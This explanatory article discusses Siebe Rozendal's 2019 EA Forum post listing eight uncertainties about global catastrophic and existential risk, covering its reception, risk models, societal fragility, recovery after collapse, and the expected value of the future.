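# Siebe Rozendal's "Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk"

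## What is the post, who wrote it and how was it received?

Siebe Rozendal published *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk* on 28 November 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the public discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The post takes about five minutes to read. In it, Rozendal sets out eight matters that researchers knew very little about, concerning disasters large enough to wreck civilisation or end the human species. He mentions artificial intelligence as one hazard among several, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and extreme climate change.

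Rozendal wrote the post after a summer at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative sponsored the visit. According to CSER's profile page for Rozendal, it ran from July to September 2019. Rozendal already had a master's degree in strategic innovation management and was finishing another in philosophy at the University of Groningen. The project was a high-level model for comparing different risks of human extinction, to help people prioritise among them. CSER's six-month report of September 2019 describes the work slightly differently. According to the report, Rozendal was one of four summer visitors in the centre's first internship scheme and worked with the CSER researcher Simon Beard on how much extinction risks matter relative to risks of collapse.

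Anyone who tries to build such a model soon finds out which of its inputs nobody has estimated properly, and the post reads like a list of those inputs. My guess is that it grew out of that work, and Rozendal does write that many of its views "crystallized" during the visit.

Rozendal states at the top of the post that the list is in no particular order and that some items may matter orders of magnitude more than others. The list covers whatever had been on Rozendal's mind, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a considered choice of the eight most important unknowns.

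Siebe Rozendal wrote the post, and any attribution to Nuño Sempere is mistaken. Sempere has published evaluations of longtermist organisations, but the post does not draw on evaluations of that sort. The likely cause of the mistake, though this is an inference, is that Sempere runs a reading site that redisplays EA Forum posts under a domain bearing Sempere's name, so a copy is easy to take for Sempere's own work. The site keeps the original bylines. For instance, its copy of Michael Aird's *A central directory for open research questions* (2020) carries Aird's username.

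### The terms and the model

Rozendal defines a hazard as an event, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, that could lead to bad outcomes. Risk is the hazard's probability multiplied by its negative consequences. Rozendal doesn't always follow this definition, since "y% risk in the next 100 years", in the item on timelines, refers only to a probability.

Three grades of outcome matter for the argument.

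- **Global disruption** is a major shock that changes the course of history without causing collapse or extinction. Rozendal's example is a nuclear war that civilisation survives, but which rearranges the balance of power and changes how people think about catastrophe for decades.
- **Global collapse** is the loss of critical infrastructure and of more than half the world's population. In 2019 that meant more than 3.8 billion deaths. It would still have left up to about as many people as were alive in the early 1970s, which is why the infrastructure half of the definition is needed: a population of that size has run an industrial civilisation before.
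- **Existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

Extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that human extinction would plausibly be a catastrophe on a massive scale, even by impartial standards and even if other species survived, partly because humans have a much higher capacity for well-being than other species now on Earth. The rest of the category is harder to define, since the word "prospects" raises the question of which futures are worth having. Greaves also considers whether a more purely descriptive definition would work.

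Longtermism, the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, makes the line between collapse and existential catastrophe very important. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive will see a collapse that kills 90% of them as nearly as bad as extinction. A longtermist will usually see extinction as far worse, because the survivors of a collapse might rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Longtermists therefore care a great deal about whether survivors would rebuild.

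Researchers commonly put these pieces together one hazard at a time, and this is the model that Rozendal questions. They list the hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and then estimate how likely collapse and extinction are if it occurs. For a hazard *h*, with the upright bar read as "given":

- P(collapse through *h*) = P(*h*) × P(collapse | *h*)
- P(extinction through *h*) = P(*h*) × P(extinction | *h*)

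As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is 20%, and that such a war would have a 10% chance of ending in collapse and a separate 1% chance of ending directly in extinction. Nuclear war then contributes a 2% chance of collapse and a 0.2% chance of extinction. If one collapse in ten is permanent, that adds another 0.2%, and the total chance of existential catastrophe through nuclear war is 0.4%. If half of all collapses are permanent, the total triples to 1.2%, even though the chance of nuclear war and the chance that it causes collapse or extinction are unchanged.

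By the same numbers, 89% of the imagined wars lead to neither collapse nor extinction, and this version of the model includes no value, good or bad, for what happens after them.

The method is attractive because it breaks an unmanageable question into parts that specialists can work on. A nuclear strategist can say something about the likelihood of war, and a climate scientist can say something about the harvests after it. But the parts are hard to estimate too. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a study from CSER, reviews how people have arrived at such probabilities. According to the summary that CSER published in early 2020, no single method is best, and people in the field still frequently cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

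Rozendal suspects that the dominant model of these risks may have the wrong structure, because it seems to assume a resilient world that only an extreme event could bring down. If so, even perfect figures for every hazard would mislead. Others have since made similar criticisms, including Cremer and Kemp, who call such threat-based models simplistic in *Democratising Risk*. Luke Kemp was at CSER during Rozendal's visit, and Rozendal cites Kemp on collapse. Rozendal is milder and doesn't propose discarding the model, but suggests using several models, including qualitative ones, in case the dominant one has blind spots.

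### The eight uncertainties

In the order of the post, they are:

1. **Timelines.** When is each hazard most likely to strike, and how should that change the comparison between hazards?
2. **Probability of recovery.** Would a large, complex society return after a global collapse?
3. **Quality of recovery.** If it did return, would its prospects be better or worse than those of the present one?
4. **Degree of fragility of society.** Does it take an extreme event to bring down the global system, or could a smaller one do it?
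5. **Long-term effects of disruption.** How far would a catastrophe short of collapse alter the course of history?
6. **Expected value of the future.** Is the future likely to be good on balance, as the usual case for preventing extinction assumes?
7. **Ways to achieve civilisational invulnerability.** How could humanity reach a lasting condition in which existential risk is very low?
8. **Other models and meta-uncertainty.** What does the standard way of modelling these risks leave out, and what else should researchers be unsure about?

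These uncertainties differ in kind. The chance of recovery is largely an empirical question, which evidence about soils, fuels and past societies could help answer. The value of the future depends on ethics as well as forecasts, and it is less clear what evidence would change the mind of someone who disagrees. Rozendal thinks a diligent researcher could discover something about the quality of recovery, but isn't sure that research on invulnerability would uncover anything valuable.

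### Reception

The post has nine comments and 85 points, the forum's tally of readers' votes. The score is respectable but not outstanding, as ten other posts from November 2019 scored higher. Three of the comments are Rozendal's own replies and one is a notice about a prize. The other five are from readers, who mostly propose further uncertainties or point to their own work.

The post took third place and $250 in the EA Forum Prize for November 2019. First place ($750) went to Ben Kuhn for a guide to starting companies in emerging markets, and second ($500) to Tyler John for a list of institutions that might protect future generations. Four judges chose the winners. Each had ten votes, plus any left over from the month before, and could give at most three to a single post.

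In the announcement, Aaron Gertler, one of the judges, gave a personal explanation of the choice. Gertler wrote that open questions drive new academic research and give academics a way into an unfamiliar field. In Gertler's view, someone could use Rozendal's list to produce such questions, though it isn't quite a set of them itself, and its citations show newcomers where to start. Gertler was already interested in such lists. In a forum thread from February of that year, *What are some lists of open questions in effective altruism?*, Gertler mentioned that the Centre for Effective Altruism hoped to give the forum a comprehensive "Open Questions" page.

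Gertler also disclosed having read a draft at Rozendal's request and made "a few minor comments", without contributing any of the content. This isn't quite consistent with the post, where Rozendal credits Gertler with suggesting research on the trade-off between reducing existential risk and the quality of the future that results. The suggestion is one sentence in one item, and under the voting rules Gertler could have supplied at most three votes, but the post's most detailed praise did come from someone who had made a small contribution to it.

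CSER briefly mentioned the post by title in its account of what its summer visitors had produced, calling it "a useful report". CSER was describing its own visitor's work to its supporters, so it was hardly a neutral reviewer. The remark shows little except that the centre counted the post as a result of the visit.

The evidence on whether lists like this one lead to research, as Gertler's reasoning supposes, is thin and mostly discouraging. When Aird was assembling the directory in 2020, Gertler wrote back that it was unclear how often people looked at such lists when choosing what to work on. Edo Arad, who had published a list of research projects the year before, reported that nobody had been in touch to take one on. In December 2021, Aird knew of no one who had definitely picked a project from the directory and finished it, though one researcher said that it regularly helped them decide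 what to study next. None of this evidence concerns Rozendal's list, which the directory does not include, but there is no obvious reason why that list should have done better.

The directory does include a much longer list on the same topics, *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), which Aird wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis. It is an outline that breaks broad questions into narrower ones, and most of Rozendal's items have a close counterpart there. Aird asks how resilient society is, how likely recovery from collapse is, and how total existential risk will change over time. Aird covers the worry about the quality of recovery as the possibility of a "scarred" recovery, in which technology and the economy return but the long-term outlook stays worse than before, and calls invulnerability "existential security".

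Aird's outline is more useful than the post to someone looking for a question small enough to answer. Under recovery, for example, Aird asks how many people a society needs for economic specialisation and technological development, which a researcher could start on soon. The outline also covers subjects that Rozendal does not, such as when to donate and how to build a movement. But it consists almost entirely of questions, whereas Rozendal takes positions, for instance that the available research does not justify confidence about recovery. Aird also arranges much of the outline by technology and hazard, with headings for AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, which is close to the arrangement Rozendal wanted readers to be wary of.

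*Crucial questions* does not name Rozendal's post in its text or footnotes, although Aird keeps most of the references in separate notes documents, which may link to it. Rozendal influenced the collection in other ways. Convergence Analysis thanks Rozendal for comments on an early draft, and Aird shows where the collection fits using a diagram of levels of research, from values through strategy to tactics. The diagram comes from *A case for strategy research*, an article by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson.

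## How do the timing of hazards and the fragility of society change estimates of risk?

The hazard-by-hazard model treats each hazard as if it were the only one that century, even though hazards occur in some order and all affect the same society. Four of Rozendal's uncertainties (1, 4, 5 and 8) are about the errors this causes.

### Timelines

People often state existential risk as a percentage for the next hundred years, assuming no other catastrophe happens first. Rozendal objects that risk is probably uneven over such a period (climate risk grows as temperatures rise, for instance) and that an early catastrophe can pre-empt a later one. Comparisons of two hazards should therefore discount the risk from each by the chance that another catastrophe happens first.

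Let p1 be the probability of the earlier catastrophe, and p2 the probability of the later one if the earlier never happens. Let q be the chance that the earlier catastrophe, if it does happen, prevents the later one. The earlier catastrophe then occurs and blocks the later one with probability q × p1, so the later risk falls to:

p2 × (1 − q × p1)

Rozendal gives the example of a 10% risk of climate catastrophe by 2050, which he says reduces the existential risk from AI after 2050 by only a tenth. An AI risk of 20% would fall to 18%. He uses the example to answer an argument he often heard outside effective altruism, that nobody should worry about futuristic risks such as AI because climate catastrophe is so likely in the near term.

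One reader replied with a case that seems to point the other way. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a biological existential catastrophe before 2030 and, if it doesn't happen, a 90% chance of one from AI between 2030 and 2050. The total risk is 99%, with 90 percentage points from biology and 9 from AI, so the earlier risk "overshadows" the later one. The AI figure comes from the same formula with a different p1: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. Rozendal answered that this was what the item on timelines meant, and added that researchers should also discount each hazard by the probability of achieving invulnerability first. Lasting safety would prevent later catastrophes, just as an earlier extinction would.

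Both examples use a q of 1. That is right for the reader's example, because human extinction would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, but it is doubtful for Rozendal's. A climate catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people, many of them with computers. If such a catastrophe had a 50% chance of stopping AI development, the AI risk in his example would fall from 20% to 19%.

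Even that reduction may be too large, because the formula assumes that a catastrophe either blocks the later hazard or leaves its probability unchanged. Survivors who trusted each other less might build AI more recklessly. If their AI risk were 40% instead of 20%, the total would be 18% from worlds without a climate catastrophe plus 2% from worlds that survived one, which makes 20%, so there would be no reduction.

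The reader also has a reason not to turn the 90 and 9 points directly into priorities, because eliminating either the biological risk or the AI risk would cut the total from 99% to 90%. Preventing one catastrophe does little if the other happens anyway. The order still matters for other reasons, such as the years people would live in between and how long the work can wait.

The reader also pointed out that existential catastrophes happen at most once, so we can't estimate their probabilities from past frequencies. The formula works equally well with degrees of belief, but those vary widely. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Using the highest answer as p1 reduces later risks by a tenth, while using the lowest leaves them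 essentially unchanged.

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have changed a great deal since 2019, including during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised the group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

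Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

A broader panel expects a longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) collected forecasts in April and May from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert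 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, and the panel answered before METR's estimate appeared. The panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of progress on at least one short-term question. Its median experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a human about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already passed the three-hour mark.

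The earlier AI becomes dangerous, the less time there is for another catastrophe to happen first. Rozendal's 10% climate risk, spread evenly from 2019, is about a third of a percentage point a year. If the dangerous period for AI starts at the end of 2027, the chance that a climate catastrophe comes before it is less than half a percent. If it starts in 2050, the chance is about 8%. On the shorter forecasts, then, AI comes first, and the question is how much to discount the risks that come after it. Rozendal anticipated this case, writing that anyone nearly certain of superintelligence before 2100 should heavily discount existential risk after that date.

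That follows only if superintelligence would either end humanity or make it safe. If it did neither, pandemics and nuclear wars would still be possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one caused by AI at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The median for any cause is 15% by 2100. So even in the rapid scenario, experts attribute only about two-thirds of the danger to AI, and they expect much of the danger to come after 2050.

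### Fragility

The discussion so far is based on the assumption that global society is resilient, which Rozendal doubts. Complex systems can look stable until they suddenly fail, and Rozendal gives the financial system in 2008 as an example. If global society is fragile in the same way, work on particular hazards is misguided and the effort should go into resilience.

Suppose, for example, that a fragile society faces ten kinds of moderate shock, any of which would cause it to collapse. If each has an independent 10% chance of occurring in a given decade, the chance of collapse in that decade is 65%. Eliminating one kind of shock lowers it to 61%. Making society robust enough to survive half of all shocks lowers it to 40%, without requiring anyone to predict which shock will occur. In a resilient society, the same ten shocks would hardly matter, and the few extreme hazards would deserve the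 attention they usually get.

David Manheim replied to the post with a preprint on this subject, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018). It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which inventing is like drawing balls from an urn, and one of them may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In the later version, *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim suggests that civilisation could collapse without a black ball, because harmless and mixed inventions could accumulate until the whole structure is unstable. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, the probability of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

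In the simplest version of the mechanism, a system needs all its parts to work. If part *i* fails with probability F*i*, independently of the others, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F1)(1 − F2)…(1 − F*n*). A system with a hundred parts that each fail 1% of the time therefore fails 63% of the time. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals and could borrow from its neighbours, with a modern one that depends on satellites, chip factories and remote servers. Because many farms now share those dependencies, they can fail together.

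Real systems have substitutes and backups, as Manheim acknowledges, and for this reason the argument needs further conditions:

- At least one critical system, such as agriculture, must keep trading resilience for efficiency.
- Economic growth must not produce such abundance that robustness becomes cheap.
- Weaknesses must be hard to find in advance.
- For a collapse, societies must also be unable to return to simpler technology, and failures must spread or share a cause.

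Manheim's evidence is strongest on failures with a shared cause. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut one factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. Manheim also makes a good economic argument that a firm can't lose more than it is worth, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for everyone who depends on it. Moderate spending on reliability may even make things worse, because when failures are rare, engineers have time to build much larger systems that depend on the weak point before it fails.

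The paper gives good reasons to look for fragility, but no date or rate to compare with the forecasts for AI. Over an "indefinitely" long period, any yearly risk that never shrinks adds up to near certainty. Manheim calls the risk in farming "likely not yet critical", and notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be.

More recent work explains how society's fragility contributes to risk but doesn't estimate how much it adds. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025) divides the problem into hazards, the vulnerability of the system they strike, the amplification of the damage, and latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would create a latent risk, because temperatures would jump if a catastrophe stopped the spraying. The review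 argues that societies have become more vulnerable as they have grown more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology.

Arnscheidt's team points out that links between regions help them absorb small shocks, because one region can make up another's shortfall, but also spread large failures everywhere. The world came through the 2008 crisis, COVID-19 and the blocked Suez Canal in 2021 without collapsing, as either a resilient society or a well-connected but fragile one that had not yet met a large enough shock would have done. Rozendal's 2008 example therefore shows how suddenly a system can fail, but is much weaker evidence about whether civilisation would fail with it.

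### Disruption without collapse

If society is fairly resilient, a major hazard will usually cause disruption rather than collapse, and the hazard model assigns no value to what happens afterwards. Rozendal thinks the model may therefore omit a large part of what is at stake.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard has a 20% chance of causing a disruption that reduces the value of the future by 1%, and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, which eliminates all of that value. The expected loss is 0.2% from disruption and 0.1% from extinction, so disruption accounts for twice as much expected loss even though it does only a hundredth of the damage when it happens. The two expected losses would be equal if a disruption reduced the value of the future by 0.5%.

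Even the half percent is hard to justify. If the future could last for millions of years, a loss that fades after three centuries is far less than half a percent of its value. The estimate also requires the effects to be bad on balance. Rozendal notes that the Second World War plausibly contributed to the empowerment of women. If disruptions were as likely to improve the long-run future by 1% as to damage it by 1%, the expected loss would be zero.

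A disruption could most plausibly have a permanent effect by changing society's chance of surviving the next hazard. A war that raises the chance of extinction over the following decades by one percentage point reduces the expected value of the future by about 1%, even if its effects on culture fade. But it is uncertain whether a war would raise or lower the risk of extinction, since survivors might take catastrophe more seriously and become safer.

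Researchers can estimate how likely some disruptions are. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. It is much harder to estimate how much this would harm the long-run future. Another reader of the post linked to small polls on the long-run harm from agricultural catastrophes and from the loss of electricity and industry, and agreed that there was a lot of uncertainty.

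### Other models, and outcomes missing from all of them

One of the alternative models Rozendal suggests, taken from Phil Torres, covers agential risk, meaning danger from people's actions, whether intentional or not. It groups a terrorist's engineered virus with a laboratory accident and a mistaken missile launch, and focuses on who could cause a disaster and why.

Another suggestion is to consider "boring apocalypses", catastrophes that develop slowly through many interacting causes. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) define existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. An earthquake threatens a city only if its buildings can collapse (vulnerability) and it stands in an earthquake zone (exposure). People neglect some vulnerabilities, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, and keep others on purpose. States that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch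 on warning, for example, accept some chance of an accidental war in exchange for a stronger deterrent. Liu and colleagues worry that a technical fix for one hazard could give policymakers a false sense of security while other routes to catastrophe remain. They accept, though, that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, would be so overwhelming that vulnerability would hardly matter.

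In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues sort scenarios by the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads worldwide, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In their asteroid example, nobody can deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the air and blocks sunlight, and the food supply fails. This classification is useful because it shows where very different hazards share a step. Supervolcanoes and nuclear wars could also block sunlight, so ways of producing food with little sunlight would help in all three cases. Funders who budget by hazard could easily undervalue such a project.

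A reader called Matt proposed adding the path a catastrophe takes across the Earth. A pandemic probably reaches well-connected regions first, and a robot army would spread from wherever its owners stored it. Matt thought such patterns were "completely unknown", but that knowing them could help people put defences where there was still time to use them. Rozendal replied that this was related to the spread mechanisms in Avin and colleagues, and that people did know something about it. Nuclear winter would probably hit the northern hemisphere harder, because nearly all the targets are there, and in an epidemic a new case in a new country is more threatening than another in the same place. These examples fairly correct "completely unknown", but Matt's request still stands, because readers can't tell from a list of spread mechanisms how much warning each place would have.

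*Democratising Risk* presents both classifications as alternatives to the field's usual approach and objects that few people use them. In May 2021, the original paper on boring apocalypses had 24 citations, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers combined. Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that reliance on threat-based models and expected-value calculations keeps the field behind best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. Cooke, in a guide that Nuño Sempere edited, similarly criticises effective altruists and forecasters.

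Citation counts are poor evidence of which model is right, but the complaint about method is harder to dismiss because disaster researchers have long studied vulnerability. However, the alternatives are more useful for deciding where to look than how much to spend, and a funder choosing between pandemics and AI still needs at least a rough estimate of probability.

The last uncertainty on Rozendal's list is about what researchers ought to be uncertain about, and no choice of model removes it. Someone unsure whether the chance of a nuclear war is 5% or 20% can use a range or average the two, but nobody can assign a probability to an outcome they have never thought of. A careful list of hazards from 1930 would have left out nuclear winter, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission. Arnscheidt's team calls it "deep uncertainty" when people know neither the full set of possible outcomes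 nor their likelihoods.

Assigning 5% to "other" doesn't solve this, because a decision depends on whether a policy makes the unknown outcomes more or less likely, and we can't learn that from the 5%. Unknown risks make general resilience look better, since stored food is useful in catastrophes that nobody predicted, but new safeguards also add complexity and can fail in unforeseen ways. Avin and colleagues hope that unexplored combinations of systems and spread mechanisms in their scheme will lead researchers to some of the unknowns. The scheme may well help researchers find new combinations of familiar parts, but it would not have led them to a new phenomenon such as fission.

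## Would civilisation recover from a collapse, and how good would the future be?

On a longtermist view, the harm done by a global collapse depends mostly on what the survivors' descendants do afterwards. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, discuss the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite.

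This reasoning holds only if the remaining 1% rebuild civilisation. If the eighty million survivors went back to foraging until an asteroid killed their descendants, a war that killed 99% of people would destroy almost as much of the future as extinction would. Rozendal notes that the case for focusing on emerging technologies, rather than on hazards that would "only" cause collapse, depends heavily on recovery being likely.

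Let *r* be the probability of recovery, and *v* the value of the recovered future relative to a future without the collapse. The share of the future's value that a collapse destroys, in expectation, is:

1 − *r* × *v*

Suppose the chance of recovery, *r*, is 0.9. If the recovered future is as good as the one it replaces (*v* = 1), the collapse destroys 10% of the future's value. If *v* = 0.7, it destroys 37%. Someone who estimated the chance of recovery correctly but ignored the quality of the recovered future could therefore underestimate the loss by a factor of nearly four. If *v* = 1.2, the collapse would improve the long-run future by 8%, even though billions of people would have died in it.

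Alexandrie and Eden give a reason *v* might be low even if every survivor's descendants flourish. If later populations grow in proportion to the number of people alive now, a war that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been. If population instead returns to a ceiling set by land and resources, the loss is temporary. They argue that in standard population models, interventions other than preventing extinction can have benefits that last just as long.

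People who see no value in creating additional happy lives have less reason to care about recovery. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, so preventing it could still be very cost-effective on this view.

### Would survivors rebuild?

The usual case for optimism is that survivors would have a lot of time. Rozendal puts the Earth's remaining habitability at 100 million to a billion years, and cites a 2019 paper on natural risks by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They infer from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humans spent most of that time in small groups without agriculture, so the record is fairly relevant to the survivors of a collapse.

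These limits are less reassuring if recovery is slow. Over 10,000 years, an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to an 11% chance of extinction, and an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to 51%. The true risk may be far lower than either, but the record alone doesn't prove that it is.

Survivors would also need a suitable climate and enough resources. Humans went without farming for most of their history and took it up after the last ice age, when the climate was unusually stable. Rozendal asks how much of the future would have a climate that suits agriculture. He also worries about resources for a second industrial revolution, since people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Metal should be less of a problem, because survivors could salvage it from the ruins. He cites a rule of thumb from Luke Kemp that the later the collapse, the worse the prospects, but adds that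 nobody knows how much worse.

Rozendal's other objection is that there is no single *r* to estimate, because it depends on the catastrophe. A pandemic leaves buildings, libraries and soil intact, while a nuclear winter ruins harvests for years. If the two were equally likely, and the chance of recovery were 95% after the pandemic and 60% after the nuclear winter, the average would be about 78%, which is wrong for both. Rozendal concludes that confidence about recovery is unjustified.

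The best-known later study, Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), addresses a narrower question. Rodriguez considered scenarios in which 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people die, and asked whether the survivors could feed themselves and maintain their numbers. She judged direct extinction unlikely in each, including the worst, which would leave nearly 800,000 people alive. This is good evidence that some people would survive a collapse, but it leaves open whether their descendants would rebuild industry.

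### What the surveys found

Most estimates of the long-term loss come from surveys. The polls that a reader posted under Rozendal's list come from the work of David Denkenberger, who studies ways to feed people after catastrophes. For *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger surveyed 31 researchers of global catastrophic risk and got seven replies, including his own. On average, the respondents expected a full-scale nuclear war to reduce humanity's long-term potential by 17%, and a 10% shortfall in world food production to reduce it by 5%.

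The figures changed a lot before publication. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) report in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* that 25% of the 32 people asked responded, which makes eight people, two of them co-authors. The mean losses were 42% and 13%. If these eight answers are the original seven plus one, the new one would have to be 217% to raise the nuclear average that far. The published model uses the survey answers directly instead of fitting smooth distributions to them, which may explain some of the gap.

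Individuals disagree just as much. In the published survey model, the loss from nuclear war runs from 1% at the 5th percentile to 90% at the 95th. Anders Sandberg, a co-author who gave separate estimates, put the mean losses at 7% for nuclear war and 0.03% for the food shortfall. His estimate for the food shortfall differs from the survey's by a factor of more than 400.

For *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues polled the audience of a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco about a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. The mean estimate was a 16% loss, against 7% in Sandberg's estimates. As Denkenberger and colleagues explain in the version they published in 2021, respondents chose among ranges, and the team recorded "10% to 100%" as 30%. Half of the respondents chose that range.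 Someone certain that civilisation would never return therefore counted as expecting a 30% loss, and the mean could not have exceeded 30% whatever people believed. Recording the top range at its midpoint of 55% would have raised the mean to about 28%.

These polls measure the whole loss of long-term potential, not the chance of recovery alone. A 16% loss could mean an 84% chance of recovery with no decline in quality, or a 95% chance with *v* at 0.88. The samples are also small and include the people running the study, so the polls are better evidence of the lack of research Rozendal complains about than of any particular *r*.

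### Would the recovered society be better or worse?

According to Rozendal, the standard approach is to say that nobody can answer this question and assume that a recovered civilisation would be as good as the present one on average, with a wide spread. He would rather have researchers look for likely differences. A society that rebuilt with less fossil fuel might put less pressure on the climate. It might also reinvent weapons of mass destruction, and Rozendal thinks the early period after their discovery is much riskier than the present. If that period carried a 15% chance of ending civilisation for good, going through it again would by itself reduce *v* to 0.85.

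A collapse could also change what people value. Denkenberger and colleagues worry that trauma might make later catastrophes, such as global totalitarianism, more likely. A commenter on their draft expected the opposite, because people who had lived through one catastrophe would work harder to prevent the next. Ross Tieman, a co-author, replied that small groups struggling for food and water could not coordinate globally, and that harsh conditions might favour stable but repressive societies whose rulers held the leftover technology. Tieman's reply is convincing for the first few generations, but if rebuilding takes a thousand years, neither the repression nor the determination to prevent another catastrophe seems likely to last that long.

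Some evidence comes from smaller collapses in the past. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp surveys the fall of states and empires over thousands of years and argues that ordinary people were often better off afterwards, because the states that fell had exploited them. But he expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because people now depend on global systems and states have nuclear weapons. Past collapses were also regional, so people could leave, and neighbours preserved crops, tools and writing. Both would be harder in a global collapse.

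### Is the future good on balance?

This arithmetic depends on the future having positive value. If the future would contain more misery than happiness, preventing extinction does harm, and the 37% "loss" above is a gain. Rozendal notes that many people don't share the usual optimism about the future.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defend that optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Their central argument is about what future agents will want. They argue that the futures that matter most are those in which someone deliberately uses vast resources to create value or disvalue, and that many more people want to create happiness than suffering. They rely less on extrapolating from the total welfare of people and animals alive today, because the result depends heavily on how much weight farmed and wild animals get, and because today's world is a poor guide to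 one shaped by people with far more power. They add that if humans died out, other agents might eventually take their place and do worse. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and improve cooperation, which would make the future better if humanity survives.

Rozendal calls such arguments speculative. Their weak point seems to be unintended suffering. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, but billions do because people want cheap meat. The arguments hold only if deliberately created happiness outweighs such suffering, even in a civilisation spread over many stars.

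A more modest argument for preventing extinction is that it keeps options open. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if they conclude that the future is bad they can still choose to end it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Rozendal refers readers to a section of his master's thesis called *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, and to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who also find this value limited. The option helps only if people use it in bad futures, but a cruel or divided civilisation would be unlikely to do so, and one wise and coordinated enough to give up its own existence for moral reasons would probably have made its future good already.

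Rozendal's other reservation concerns "which world gets saved". Whatever prevents extinction also changes the world that survives. Surviving worlds are also more likely to have had some wisdom and coordination, which makes their futures look better than average. But the worlds that were rescued from extinction could be worse than the average survivor. In an invented example, half of all possible worlds are careful, with a 5% chance of extinction and a future worth +10 if they survive. The other half are reckless, with a 50% chance of extinction and a future worth −2. The average surviving world is then worth about +5.9. If a lucky accident rescued all the worlds that would otherwise have died, about 91% of those rescued would be reckless, and the average rescued world would be worth about −0.9. Making reckless worlds careful would be much better than rescuing them by luck, which is why the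 claim that extinction work improves cooperation matters so much to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case.

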